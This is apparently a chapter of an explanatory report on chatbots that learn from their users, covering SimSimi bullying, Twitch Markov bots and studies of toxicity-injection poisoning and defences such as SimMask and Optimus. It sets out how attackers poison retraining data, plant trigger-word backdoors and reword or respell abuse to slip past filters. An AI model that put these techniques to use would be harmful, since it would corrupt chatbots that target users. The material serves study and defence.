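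Miller and colleagues also recommend controlled experiments with volunteers before a public release. Microsoft had already run what Lee called "extensive user studies with diverse user groups", but these did not prevent the attack. Volunteers who want a pleasant chat have little reason to dictate a slur. Testers told to make Tay say offensive things would have had a better chance of finding the command. Strangers without access to the code found it on the first day.

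## SimSimi and Twitch chat bots: bots taught by their users

Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether Tay stored what people typed and repeated it to others, but SimSimi, a South Korean chatbot launched in 2002, certainly does. According to its page in Apple's app store, tens of millions of people have taught it every word it says. Many Twitch bots also store what people write in the chat, even though those people are mostly talking to each other.

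### Two ways of storing users' words

Users teach SimSimi by entering a question and the answer the bot should give. *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform* (Song, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the bot chooses its replies from 141.6 million such pairs. It compares each incoming message with the stored pairs and picks the most suitable answer. As The Next Web's *This obscure Korean bot has quietly turned into a swearing machine* (2016) explained, SimSimi does not learn from ordinary conversation, so an insult typed in a chat is not added to its replies unless somebody also enters it as a lesson.

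As with verbatim echo, the person who teaches the bot an answer controls its whole wording, but here other users receive it. How often the answer appears depends on how many others have been taught for the same message. If "Hello" had 10,000 taught answers and the program chose among them at random, a planted one would appear on average once in 10,000 greetings. If nobody had taught SimSimi anything about a particular schoolgirl, the first answer taught for her full name could appear every time someone typed it.

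Most Twitch bots of this kind use Markov chains. *TwitchMarkovChain*, which the developer tomaarsen published in 2019, reads the chat and records which word followed each pair of words. The documentation uses the example messages "Curly fries are the worst kind of fries" and "Loud people are the reason I don't go to the movies anymore". After "are the", the bot can continue with "worst" or "reason", so it might write "Loud people are the worst kind of fries".

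Here an attacker can win by repetition. Suppose that the bot has recorded 20 continuations of "are the", none of them offensive, and one user adds the same slur 80 times. The probability that the bot picks the slur after "are the" is now

80 ÷ (20 + 80) = 80%

even if the original 20 continuations came from 20 different people. If the program counted each user only once per phrase, the slur's share would be 1 in 21, or about 5%. As with the similar rule proposed for Tay, a group of raiders could still get round that limit.

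The 80% applies only when the bot reaches "are the", which may be rare in a random sentence. But tomaarsen's bot lets anyone in the chat supply the first words of a message for it to finish, so an attacker can start it from those words. A streamer can switch this option off.

### Thailand, Ireland and Brazil

SimSimi became popular in Thailand in early 2012. Its first Thai users eagerly taught it politics and profanity, according to Fierce Network's *Who is responsible for the actions of a self-learning artificial intelligence (AI)?*, and parents complained about what it said to their children. PRI (2012) reported that the developer agreed to take a list of Thai curse words and erase them.

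The technology minister also warned users that they could be prosecuted for posting libellous remarks online, even if SimSimi had generated them (Saiyasombut, 2012, *Foul-mouthed chat app has Thai Cultural Heralds up in arms*). Someone who shared a screenshot could therefore have been in more trouble than the stranger who had taught the bot the remark. Some accounts say Thailand banned SimSimi, but PRI and The Nation's *Libel warning over sharp-tongued chat robot* described only the request to remove rude answers and the warning to users.

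Five years later, pupils in Ireland used SimSimi to bully one another. It had become the country's most downloaded app, according to The Irish Times' *SimSimi app linked to bullying suspends access to Irish users*. Pupils taught it to respond to one another's names with insults, which anyone who typed in the name could read. In the BBC's *SimSimi*, a Dublin teacher said that primary school children typed in their own names and were told they were too fat or too ugly. Her 15-year-old son said that nobody could tell who had written the insults.

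A list of curse words does little against this kind of abuse, because "fat" is an ordinary word and only a pupil's classmates would understand some of the jokes. Webwise, an Irish internet safety service, described other safeguards in the app: a switch for turning off "bad words", a button for reporting answers, and a tool that stopped others from teaching SimSimi about your name. The name tool was the most useful because it worked before anyone had seen an insult, but a child had to know about the app to use it, and classmates could switch to a nickname. Reporting was also slow. A mother who complained about abuse attached to her daughter's name was told to wait 15 days, according to The Journal's *What is SimSimi and how has it been used* (2017).

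SimSimi's developer cut off Irish users on 29 March 2017, The City's *The digital playground bully* (2017) reported. People could still download the app, but it answered every message with "I do not talk in Ireland for a while", according to The Journal's *Controversial 'bullying' app SimSimi goes offline in Ireland*. The BBC found that children in Northern Ireland could still use SimSimi, and schools and police there were warning parents about it.

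In April 2018 the developer also suspended the app in Brazil after complaints about sexual language, bullying and death threats. The app later returned, and in 2024 Apple's store listed it as "SimSimi Brazil 18" with an age rating of 17+. SimSimi said it restricted the app by age because it could not guarantee perfect safety. The app was in Apple's Brazilian store in April 2026.

The City also quotes a notice from the Windows app store that SimSimi's words are "totally taught by users and not intended by the developer". Users did teach it the words, but the developer had built a system that let one child store an anonymous remark about another and showed it to anyone who typed that child's name. The developer could have switched off teaching about people's names without closing the whole service.

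### A quarter of the taught pairs

Song and colleagues, one of whom works for SimSimi, studied two English datasets from 2019 to 2021. The first contains 40,152 question-answer pairs that users taught the bot. The second contains 6,254,261 user messages, each with SimSimi's reply, from live chats with 168,305 people.

SimSimi's users also labelled the taught pairs, in return for credit they could spend in the app. They judged five examples at a time, two of which had known answers, and the program rejected the work of anyone who got those wrong. Ten people judged each pair, and with a cut-off of five votes, 25.38% of the pairs counted as offensive.

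If the same proportion held for all 141.6 million pairs, about 36 million would be offensive. This is a rough estimate, because the sample covers only a few years and one of SimSimi's 81 languages. The proportion of offensive replies could also be much lower or higher than a quarter, because some pairs come up far more often than others and SimSimi filters its conversations. The labellers were SimSimi users, who may be harder to offend than the parents who complained.

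Many conversations were sexual from the start. Song and colleagues searched the live data for words typical of 14 topics and found 561,878 stretches of conversation that matched one. Sex accounted for 47.9% of them, followed by small talk (20.5%) and food (9.8%). Some of these users were role-playing rather than attacking anyone, so blocking every sexual message would block much of what people came for. But a sexual reply would be unacceptable if the user were a child who had only typed her name.

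### What happened after a refusal

SimSimi already had a filter during this period. When a message broke its rules, the bot gave a stock answer such as "I will not answer that sentence". Song and colleagues found 319,059 refusals, 5.1% of the live pairs, and looked for users who then tried again with an altered spelling:

1. They took up to three messages that the user sent after the refusal.
2. They compared each with the refused message by edit distance, which is the smallest number of characters that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other.
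3. If the distance was less than three, they counted the message as a retry.
4. If SimSimi gave a meaningful answer instead of another refusal, they counted the retry as a success.

They found 26,930 retries, or 8.4% of the refusals, and 73.55% of these succeeded. That makes about 19,800 successful retries.

This method finds more evasion with some tricks than with others. Suppose again that "lettuce" is a terrible insult and SimSimi has just refused it.

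| Next message | Edit distance | Counted as a retry? |
|---|---|---|
| lèttuce | 1 | Yes |
| l3ttuc3 | 2 | Yes |
| let us | 3 | No |
| l e t t u c e | 6 | No |

The method therefore misses spaces between letters, most sound-alike phrases and any complete rewording. It also misses people who waited until their fourth message to try again, and people who used an altered spelling from the start and were never refused, which experienced users are especially likely to do. The true number of evasions was probably much higher than 26,930.

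Some of the 26,930 may not have been evasions, though. Live messages averaged only about 15 characters, and two edits can turn a short word into an unrelated one. If "kale" were forbidden, a user who gave up and typed "cake" would count as having evaded the filter. The filter may also have refused some harmless messages, whose writers had good reason to try again.

The success rate measures how often an altered message got past the filter and drew a normal answer, which may have been harmless. If a user disguises an insult and SimSimi answers "Lol", the attempt counts as a success even though SimSimi said nothing offensive. Still, the filter offered little protection against determined users, because changing one or two characters got three in four known offensive messages past it.

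### Learning from sentences with missing words

Song and colleagues built a detector called SimMask to catch such messages. They reasoned that when a user misspells an insult, the rest of the sentence is often still as hostile as before. If a model learned to recognise "You are a rotten ___", the spelling of the last word would not matter much.

SimMask starts from a language model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that the program can calculate how similar two sentences are. During training, the program copies each sentence and hides each word in the copy with a probability of 30%. It then uses contrastive learning, which adjusts the model so that the numbers for a sentence and its copy become more similar to each other and less similar to those for the other sentences in the same batch.

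In its usual form, the calculation looks like this:

contrastive error = −ln(e^(s ÷ T) ÷ sum of e^(x ÷ T) over all the comparisons)

Here s is the similarity between the sentence and its masked copy, x stands for each similarity in turn, including s, and T is a constant that controls how sharply the program distinguishes between them. Suppose T is 0.5, the sentence's similarity to its masked copy is 0.9, and its similarity to each of two other sentences is 0.1. The masked copy then has a share of 71%, and the error is 0.34. If the similarity to the masked copy were 0.3, its share would fall to 43% and the error would rise to 0.85. Training lowers the error, so it pushes the model to treat a sentence and its masked copy as nearly the same.

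On its own, this would not teach the model which sentences are offensive. The program therefore adds a second error, which measures how badly the model predicts human labels:

total error = labelling error + 0.15 × contrastive error

Song and colleagues tried hiding only offensive words, only inoffensive words, or any words. The F1 scores (explained below) were almost identical, at 0.719, 0.723 and 0.726. So an operator could hide words at random without needing a list of offensive ones.

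However, the method needs other words around the slur. If a user types only a misspelled slur, hiding it leaves no context. This is likely to happen often with messages as short as SimSimi's.

### How well the detector worked

For the main comparison, Song and colleagues trained their models on 30,588 Wikipedia comments, half of them toxic. They tested the models on other Wikipedia comments, on 10,000 sentences that users had taught SimSimi, and on ConvAbuse, a collection of messages from conversations with chatbots.

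| Method | Taught pairs, accuracy | Taught pairs, F1 | Wikipedia, F1 | ConvAbuse, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call everything offensive | 0.254 | 0.202 | 0.087 | 0.130 |
| Call everything harmless | 0.746 | 0.427 | 0.475 | 0.459 |
| Word frequencies | 0.497 | 0.495 | 0.684 | 0.644 |
| BERT, ordinary training | 0.664 | 0.645 | 0.708 | 0.803 |
| SupCon | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| SimCSE | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.693 | 0.812 |
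| SimMask | 0.744 | 0.711 | 0.749 | 0.811 |

BERT is a widely used language model. SupCon and SimCSE are other forms of contrastive learning. SupCon draws together sentences with the same label, while SimCSE processes each sentence twice, with different parts of the network switched off each time.

On the taught pairs, SimMask's accuracy of 0.744 is no better than the 0.746 that a program would get by calling everything harmless. Such a program would be right about the three quarters of pairs that are harmless but would never find an offensive one. The F1 score corrects for this by combining precision (the share of flagged texts that are offensive) with recall (the share of offensive texts that are flagged). The published figures are consistent with an average of two F1 scores, one for offensive texts and one for harmless texts. By that measure, a program that flags nothing scores about 0.85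 on the harmless texts and zero on the offensive ones, for an average of 0.43, far below SimMask's 0.711.

For 1,000 taught pairs, of which 254 are offensive, the scores imply that SimMask would find about 204 of the offensive pairs and miss 50. It would also wrongly flag about 206 of the 746 harmless pairs, so about half of the pairs it flagged would be harmless. BERT with ordinary training would find slightly more offensive pairs, about 216, but wrongly flag nearly 300 harmless ones.

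This balance is quite good for cleaning SimSimi's stock of answers. Discarding every flagged pair would reduce the proportion of offensive pairs from 25% to about 9%. If the same detector screened users' messages, and those messages resembled the taught pairs, SimSimi would refuse more than a quarter of the harmless ones.

SimMask's lead over its closest rivals is less certain. It was level with SimCSE on ConvAbuse, and Song and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two methods' F1 scores, despite the large gap on the taught pairs. The choice of training text may matter as much as masking. When Song and colleagues trained SimMask on ConvAbuse instead of Wikipedia comments, its F1 score there rose from 0.811 to 0.850, and SimCSE reached 0.848.

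SimMask did sometimes recognise meaning that the other models missed. It flagged sexual innuendo that contained no obscene words, and it passed "do you like black pink?". BERT and SimCSE had misjudged this question about a pop group because of words such as "black".

Song and colleagues tested the models on altered spelling by having a program change 30% of the words in the Wikipedia test comments. The program inserted a space, deleted a letter, swapped two letters or substituted a similar-looking character. SimMask's F1 score fell by 4.51%, SimCSE's by 4.89% and BERT's by 8.15%. The changes therefore lowered the scores of both contrastive methods less than that of the ordinarily trained BERT, but masking gave little extra protection over SimCSE.

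The test altered words at random, so it usually left the offensive word readable, whereas someone trying to get a slur past a filter would alter the slur itself. Song and colleagues had thousands of real retries from SimSimi's users, which would have made a harder and more relevant test, but they report no results for them.

### Unlearning deleted messages

The makers of Twitch bots usually rely on simpler defences. TwitchMarkovChain has a list of banned words that the bot should neither learn nor say, and moderators can add to it while the bot is running by sending the bot a private message. The list contains no actual insults when the program is installed, so the protection depends on which words the streamer and moderators think to add. Some bots start without a list. The developer IAmPattycakes reported that he was already running his Markov bot on a live stream while still planning to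 add a list of forbidden words.

The second defence uses the deletions that moderators already make. Whenever someone deletes a message from the chat, tomaarsen's bot unlearns its contents at five times the rate at which it learns from a normal message. In the earlier example, the slur made up 80 of the 100 continuations after "are the". If each message had added one of those 80, each deletion would remove five.

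| Messages deleted | Remaining count for the slur | Probability after "are the" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80% |
| 4 | 60 | 75% |
| 8 | 40 | 67% |
| 12 | 20 | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 0% |

The moderator has to delete only 16 messages instead of 80, which helps if some have scrolled out of sight. But the first few deletions have little effect, because the slur starts with such a large majority.

The multiplier also affects harmless phrases. If a moderator deletes "Loud people are the [slur]", the bot unlearns "are" after "Loud people" and "the" after "people are", as well as the slur. If four other viewers had each taught it "people are the", a single deletion would outweigh all four. A streamer may accept losing some ordinary phrases to get rid of a slur, but over time heavy moderation could remove a lot of harmless chat from the bot's memory.

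Speed is a more serious weakness, because the bot may speak before a moderator acts. By default, users can request a new message 20 seconds after the last one, which allows three in a minute. If a moderator took a minute to react and the attacker started each message with "are the", the chance that the bot used the slur at least once would be

1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%

Unlearning then prevents further offensive messages, but the audience has already read the earlier ones. A bot could avoid sending those messages by waiting ten minutes before learning from what a viewer wrote, and ignoring anything a moderator deleted during that time. Viewers would hardly notice the delay, but it would not help a streamer who leaves the chat unattended, as Nichols did.

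The design is still in use. In *An App That "Learns" How to Speak Based on Your Twitch Chat*, FosterBarnes offers a newer program, based on TwitchMarkovChain but easier to install. *BinyotBot* (2025) recombines fragments of chat messages going back to 2019, so a phrase that moderators missed then could reappear years later. Its Twitch page says that its output does not reflect the streamer's views, but Twitch still holds streamers responsible for what appears on their streams.

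### Recording who taught what

A bot that records where each word came from can remove exactly what one person contributed. The earlier version of *Robot*, a Twitch bot by the developer zephyrtronium, keeps each message for 15 minutes with a code for the sender. If moderators delete the message, or ban or temporarily suspend the sender, within that time, the bot removes what it learned from the message. A moderator can also tell it to forget all recent messages that contain a certain phrase.

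After 15 minutes, the bot discards the message and the sender's code but keeps the words, so an attacker who is not banned within that time has a lasting effect on its vocabulary. The code documentation, *brain* (2024), describes a function that can unlearn the word sequences in any given text, but somebody has to know which text to enter, and the remaining records do not include who taught the bot each sequence.

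A later rewrite of *Robot* links every stored word sequence to the message it came from. According to *kvbrain* (2024), the documentation for the rewritten storage, a single function removes everything learned from a given message. If the user who posted the slur 80 times is banned, the bot can delete those 80 entries and keep the other 20, without guessing with a multiplier. At the time, according to the documentation, the rewrite was unfinished and the bot running in chats still used the older version.

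Keeping such records permanently would normally create a history of what everyone has said. The rewrite reduces this risk by storing a hash instead of a username. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from the original information but very hard to reverse. The program computes it from the user's ID, the channel and the 15-minute period in which the user wrote the message. Finding everything a banned user taught in one channel over 30 days requires 30 × 96 = 2,880 hashes, which a computer can calculate almost instantly. Someone who had only the database would find it impractical to work out who sent a particular message.

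The rewrite also records which messages contributed to each sentence the bot produced. If the bot says something offensive, a moderator with access to the records could trace the words to their sources, even if the senders had seemed harmless at the time.

Other bots get a similar result with less effort. In *twitch_ebooks*, by sand-head, the command to ignore a user also deletes all of that user's earlier messages. Deleting one user's messages does not remove a phrase that other viewers have repeated, because their copies are separate. A banned user can also return with a new account, and the bot will learn from them again until someone notices.

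Both TwitchMarkovChain and Robot avoid learning from their own messages. Otherwise, each time a bot used a slur, it would become more likely to use it again. But Robot can also detect when people are posting the same text repeatedly and join in, after a number of messages set by the streamer. During a raid, it would repeat the raiders' slogan word for word unless its filter blocked it.

### Checking lessons before sharing them

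A bot can also wait for somebody to approve a lesson before learning it, rather than unlearning it later. motd.co (2013) describes @jargotron, a Twitter bot that asked people about names when it did not know enough to joke about them. After 20 minutes it counted the replies, and if most were clearly affirmative, it remembered the answer permanently. After five days of asking, it had not yet learned enough to attempt a joke.

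A vote works only if enough honest people take part. If five people answer truthfully, an attacker needs six accounts to outvote them, but if nobody else replies, one is enough. Some users were already excited to lie to @jargotron. The bot kept approved facts forever, so a single successful lie would have lasted until the bot's maker changed the program.

A maker who checks each lesson personally is harder for users to outvote, but this is only practical for a small bot. If checking a pair took five seconds, one person working eight hours a day would need 67 years to check SimSimi's 141.6 million pairs. Song and colleagues say that more than 100 million of its sentences remain unlabelled. Labelling them would take more than a billion judgements, at ten per sentence.

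The operator doesn't have to check every taught answer before the bot can use it, however. The bot could show an answer only to the person who entered it until a reviewer approved it for others. That person would still have the fun of seeing the bot repeat it, and the insults about Irish schoolchildren would have reached only the pupils who wrote them. Reviewers could start with the answers that people request most often and reject any that concern a private person's name.

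Approving answers works better for SimSimi than for a Markov bot, because SimSimi repeats each answer whole. But the program may still use an approved answer for a slightly different question. For example, "Of course, who doesn't?" is harmless after "Do you like pizza?" but offensive after "Do you hate foreigners?"

A Markov bot can combine harmless messages into an insult, much as @TwoHeadlines did with headlines, so approving every chat message would not be enough. Someone would also have to check each sentence the bot produced before it was posted.

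## Toxicity injection experiments: retraining on users' conversations

Operators who retrain a neural chatbot on its users' conversations can't delete everything a banned user taught it, as they could with a Twitch bot that records the source of every phrase. They have to find the abuse before training or train the bot again without it.

In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (2023), Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues retrained two small chatbots on poisoned conversations and measured how abusive they became.

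### Why one side of the conversation is enough

In the experiment, each round of dialogue-based learning (retraining on recent conversations) worked like this:

1. A program cuts the saved conversations into pairs. Each pair consists of a response and its context, meaning the three turns before it.
2. The program discards every pair in which the bot wrote the response, because training a bot on its own replies would reinforce its mistakes.
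3. It trains the bot on the remaining pairs, adjusting the weights so that each user's response becomes more likely after its context.
4. The new version replaces the old one.

The training program tries to reduce an error, which it calculates from the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the user's response:

error = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the probability that the bot gives to the first token after the context, p₂ is the probability it gives to the second token given the context and the first token, and so on. Suppose a user answers "Mine too", and the bot gives "Mine" a probability of 10% and "too" a probability of 20%. The error is 3.9. If training raises both probabilities to 50%, the error falls to 1.4. If the user types an insult instead, the same training makes the insult more likely.

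The program trains the bot only on the users' lines, so the bot learns to talk to people the way people talked to it. If it mentions a dog and a user answers with an insult, the next version is slightly more likely to insult someone who mentions a dog. An attacker can therefore change how the bot talks even though he can't write its lines.

### Two bots and 24,000 conversations each

Weeks and colleagues made one of the bots, DD-BART, by training a language model with 140 million weights on 13,118 everyday dialogues from websites for learners of English. The other was a version of Facebook's BlenderBot with 400 million weights, so both are tiny by today's standards. BlenderBot's makers had trained it on conversations chosen to show empathy, knowledge and personality.

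Other chatbots played the harmless users, since experiments on people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. They held 24,000 ten-turn conversations with each bot. In 1% to 40% of the conversations, an automated attacker wrote something abusive on each of its turns. Its lines came from one of three sources: a collection of 1,351 abusive tweets, a chatbot trained on abusive Reddit exchanges, or a larger language model instructed to be rude.

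After retraining each bot, the researchers gave it 1,000 harmless and 1,000 toxic inputs and used a classifier to count the toxic replies. They repeated this five times. The table shows the highest average among the three sources.

| Conversations poisoned | DD-BART, harmless inputs | DD-BART, toxic inputs | BlenderBot, harmless inputs | BlenderBot, toxic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.64% | 0.04% | 0.58% |
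| 1% | 0.12% | 13.78% | 0.20% | 4.74% |
| 10% | 3.42% | 37.80% | 2.66% | 31.78% |
| 30% | 21.98% | 60.52% | 7.60% | 43.22% |
| 40% | 35.40% | 66.54% | 8.70% | 45.64% |

With 1% of conversations poisoned, a polite user of DD-BART would get about one toxic reply in 830. At that rate, a bot that answered 100,000 polite messages a day would send about 120 toxic replies. Rude messages got toxic replies much more often, 13.78% of the time. An attacker who wants a screenshot of a toxic reply can be rude on purpose, and five attempts would give him a 52% chance of getting one.

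The training data probably explains the gap between harmless and toxic inputs. The attacker was abusive turn after turn, so most of its insults had an earlier insult in their context. The data also contained many thousands of polite answers to harmless remarks, but hardly any to insults.

Polite users received the most toxic replies when the insults added to the training conversations fitted the context. With 30% of conversations poisoned, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 21.98% of harmless inputs if the abuse came from the Reddit-trained chatbot, but only 1.52% if it came from random tweets. Virginia Tech, where the researchers work, said they were also exploring a filter that would flag abrupt changes of topic or tone. It might catch random tweets easily, but the more damaging insults stay on topic and change only the tone.

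Weeks and colleagues suspect that training on empathetic conversations protected BlenderBot. Their comparison can't confirm this, because the two bots also differed in size and training settings. A copy of BlenderBot also played BlenderBot's harmless users, which meant that much of the new training data resembled what BlenderBot would have said anyway.

The attacker's effort depends on how popular the bot is. If honest users hold 100,000 conversations between two rounds of training, an attacker needs about 1,000 to make up 1% of the total, but nearly 43,000 to make up 30%. Automated accounts could hold that many, but an operator might notice them. Weeks and colleagues did not study defences that look for suspicious accounts.

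The true rates of toxic replies were probably higher than the table suggests. In a test on Wikipedia comments, the classifier found only 65.9% of the toxic ones, and 95.8% of those it flagged were toxic. If it did equally well on the bots' replies, the true figure for DD-BART and harmless inputs at 30% poisoning would be

21.98% × 0.958 ÷ 0.659 ≈ 32%

The results are harder to apply to real bots because the users were simulated. People are less polite than chatbots, so a real bot could become abusive without an attack. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) fed posts from 4chan's politics board to two chatbots that nobody had deliberately poisoned. Around 8% of the replies were toxic, including some replies to harmless posts. An operator therefore can't conclude from an abusive reply that somebody has tampered with the training data.

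### Trigger words

An attacker can also try to make the bot abusive only when someone uses a particular word. He puts the word in a harmless sentence, lets the bot answer, and then replies with an insult. The conversation before the insult contains the word, so retraining links the word to the insult.

Weeks and colleagues used five trigger words that were rare in their data, including "manifesto" and "flexibly". They compared varied insults with more repetitive ones. The table shows how often an otherwise harmless input containing the trigger word got a toxic reply.

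| Conversations poisoned | DD-BART, varied insults | DD-BART, repetitive insults | BlenderBot, varied insults | BlenderBot, repetitive insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.38% | 0.34% | 7.44% |
| 5% | 48.80% | 68.34% | 8.06% | 28.40% |
| 10% | 74.82% | 81.56% | 6.48% | 70.58% |
| 30% | 89.62% | 97.02% | 2.18% | 99.50% |

BlenderBot resisted varied insults even when the attacker poisoned 30% of the conversations, but repetitive ones worked almost every time. Repetition makes the attack easier to find, though, because an operator can search the new conversations for phrases that occur unusually often.

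Ordinary testing would probably miss a trigger. The version of BlenderBot that was abusive 99.5% of the time after the trigger word gave toxic replies to only 0.58% of harmless inputs without it. If the trigger were a word used mainly by one religious or political group, the bot would direct its abuse mainly at that group's members. However, honest users would also say the word in polite conversations, which might weaken its link to the insults. The experiment covered only rare words, so it doesn't show how much polite use would weaken that link.

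### Filtering before training and before replying

The simplest defence that Weeks and colleagues tested uses a toxicity classifier to remove toxic responses from the training data. A double filter also checks the retrained bot's replies before they are sent. The bot generates 20 possible replies, and the filter removes the toxic ones. If it flags all 20, the bot sends the one with the lowest toxicity score, although a stock answer would be safer.

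Another defence keeps the toxic examples but labels every training pair as toxic or clean, so the model learns to associate each label with a kind of reply. When the bot is in use, the defence adds the clean label to every input.

The researchers tested these defences with 30% of the conversations poisoned, using the Reddit-trained chatbot as the attacker. The figures are for toxic inputs.

| Defence | DD-BART, plain abuse | DD-BART, reworded abuse | BlenderBot, plain abuse | BlenderBot, reworded abuse |
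|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.52% | 56.80% | 40.06% | 33.78% |
| Filter before training | 5.86% | 36.72% | 2.22% | 15.84% |
| The same, with Perspective | 10.86% | 31.00% | 10.80% | 13.14% |
| Double filter | 5.42% | 18.24% | 1.02% | 13.68% |
| Labels | 6.62% | 33.52% | 2.06% | 16.44% |

All the defences worked well against plain abuse, but the test favoured them. Weeks and colleagues had used their own classifier to select the Reddit comments for the attacking chatbot, and then to pick that chatbot's most toxic lines. Unsurprisingly, the same classifier recognised about 96% of the abuse when used as a filter. They also used it to count the toxic replies afterwards, so it was likely to miss again whatever it had missed as a filter.

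When the researchers used a classifier trained only on insults, the share of abuse it recognised fell to 70% for DD-BART and 60% for BlenderBot. Bimal Viswanath, one of the researchers, told Virginia Tech that if a filter targets one kind of abuse, "the attacker can simply change the strategy and create another type of toxic language".

To reword the abuse, a program replaced words with near-synonyms until a publicly available classifier no longer flagged the text, so the attacker did not need access to the operator's own filter. Normalisation does not help here, because every word is spelled correctly, unlike the altered insults that SimSimi's users typed. On DD-BART, the double filter still let through fewer toxic replies than the other defences, but the rate of toxic replies rose from 5.42% to 18.24%. On BlenderBot, it rose from 1.02% to 13.68%.

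Filters did better against trigger words. The link between a word and an insult depends on many examples, so a filter can weaken it without catching them all. The double filter reduced the trigger's success rate on DD-BART from 89.62% to zero for plain abuse, and from 61.56% to 13.38% for reworded abuse. Filtering only the training data left the rate for reworded abuse at 46.56%.

### Why Perspective missed most of the abuse

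Perspective, which Gehman and colleagues used on GPT-2, scores texts for toxicity from 0 to 1. Weeks and colleagues found that it caught only 17.3% of the attacker's abuse at the recommended threshold of 0.9.

A threshold of 0.9 selects only the texts that Perspective scores as almost certainly toxic. This keeps false alarms low, which suits a website that deletes people's comments automatically, but an insult with a score of 0.7 gets through. If 30% of the responses in a training set were toxic, removing 17.3% of the toxic ones would leave the set 26% toxic.

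Weeks and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.5 for the results in the table. An operator choosing training data can usually tolerate the extra false alarms, because plenty of other conversations remain. But the operator should check whose messages the filter removes. If it flags one dialect more often than others, as the blocklist for C4 did, the bot will learn less from the people who speak it.

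### Replacing abuse instead of deleting it

Several of the same researchers later developed a defence that does not depend on catching every toxic example. Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimus*, describe a method in four steps:

1. A language model that its makers have trained to refuse harmful requests reads each training pair. The program asks it whether continuing the conversation would be safe, and flags the pair if "no" is at least as likely as "yes".
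2. The program replaces each flagged response with a harmless one. This can be a fixed sentence or a sympathetic reply that another language model writes for that conversation. Cheruvu and colleagues call these replacements healing data.
3. The operator trains the chatbot on the corrected conversations.
4. A further round of training teaches the chatbot to prefer each replacement to the toxic response it replaced.

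The last step uses a method called direct preference optimisation. For a single pair of responses, the calculation is

error = −ln(1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (H − T))))

H is the logarithm of how many times more likely the harmless response has become since the step began. T is the same quantity for the toxic response, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from its earlier version. At the start, H and T are zero and the error is 0.69. If β is 0.5 and the harmless response becomes twice as likely while the toxic one becomes half as likely, H − T is 1.39 and the error falls to 0.41.

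The bot still learns to be abusive from any toxic examples that a filter misses. Preference training can reduce this effect by using the examples that the classifier does find to make the bot less likely to produce similar abuse.

Cheruvu and colleagues tested Optimus on smaller bots and on LLaMA-2, a Meta model with 7 billion weights. They poisoned 30% of one training set with offensive replies. They poisoned 10% of another with replies that agreed with toxic statements (the yea-sayer effect), expressed prejudice, or ignored signs that somebody was at risk of harm, such as self-harm. The table shows the share of toxic inputs that received toxic replies. For methods that use tailored replacements, the results include them.

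| Training of LLaMA-2 | Offensive replies | Agreement, prejudice and ignored risks |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Poisoned, no defence | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Flagged examples deleted | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| Flagged responses replaced | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| Replaced, with preference training | 1.2% | 3.2% |

Replacing the flagged responses brought most of the improvement. The replacements give the bot examples of how to answer hateful remarks, which it would lack if the responses were only deleted. With the full method, fixed sentences did slightly better (0.2%) than tailored replies (3.0%), though tailored replies usually fit the conversation better. In one test, the full method took 2.49 hours of computing instead of 1.22, which should be manageable for most operators.

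The attack succeeded on a model many times larger than DD-BART, but harmless inputs drew almost no toxic replies from any of the poisoned bots. This may be because the poison came from existing collections of abusive exchanges, not from an attacker who insulted people in the middle of harmless conversations.

Cheruvu and colleagues compared Optimus with the double filter by repeating the earlier attack on DD-BART with reworded abuse. Toxic inputs drew toxic replies 54.78% of the time without a defence, 18.08% with the double filter and 0.64% with Optimus. For trigger words, the rates were 62.18%, 15.56% and 0.04%.

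The researchers also write that Optimus can tolerate a classifier that misses 85% of one kind of abuse. Their results support this for prejudice and ignored risks, but not for agreement with toxic statements, which was the most common kind in that training set. When the classifier missed 85% of those examples, 46% of the bot's replies were toxic, compared with 13.1% for the unpoisoned model.

Attackers can also target tailored replacements, because the model that writes them takes the attackers' messages as part of its input. In one test, attackers who knew exactly which model the defence used got it to write toxic replacements for about a tenth of their examples. Optimus then reduced toxic replies only to 17.3%. Attackers can't corrupt a fixed replacement sentence this way, so it is safer for a bot that strangers are likely to attack.

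### Judging users instead of single messages

A filter that checks each message separately doesn't take into account who wrote it. Meta's researchers (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tried to use that information when they planned BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights that they opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* cites Tay as a warning about hostile users. The researchers planned to retrain their bot in large batches instead of continuously, which gives an operator time to inspect the data.

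*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) used simulated users to test ways of finding trolls. These users labelled messages as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learned from their labels. Half of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The classifier learned from only 200 messages, about ten from each user.

With honest users alone, the classifier made errors on 4% of the test messages. With the trolls included, this rose to 31%. The researchers then trained models on part of the data and used them to check the labels in the rest. Removing every label that disagreed with the model's prediction cut the error rate to 19%. Removing every user with too many disagreements cut it only to 23%, because this also discarded the trolls' correct labels. Excluding the worst users and then checking the remaining labels one by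 one cut it to 12%. Removing all the incorrect labels and no others would have cut it to 8%.

Another of their methods calculates a trust score for each message:

trust = α × trust in this message + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other messages

Suppose α and the threshold are both 0.5, and two users have each written a doubtful message that scores 0.6. If one user's other messages average 0.9 and the other user's average 0.2, the results are 0.75 and 0.4, so the program keeps the first user's message and discards the second's. In a small sample of 81 real conversations with BlenderBot 3, this method also found low-quality messages better than checking each message separately.

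None of the methods helped against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and label them all as safe. With these trolls, the error rate was 21% under ordinary training and between 28% and 38% under the methods that assessed users. This is a serious problem for dialogue-based learning, in which users don't label their messages and the program treats everything they write as a good example. An attacker can also open a new account for each conversation, which leaves little history to assess.

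### Learning from ratings instead of users' words

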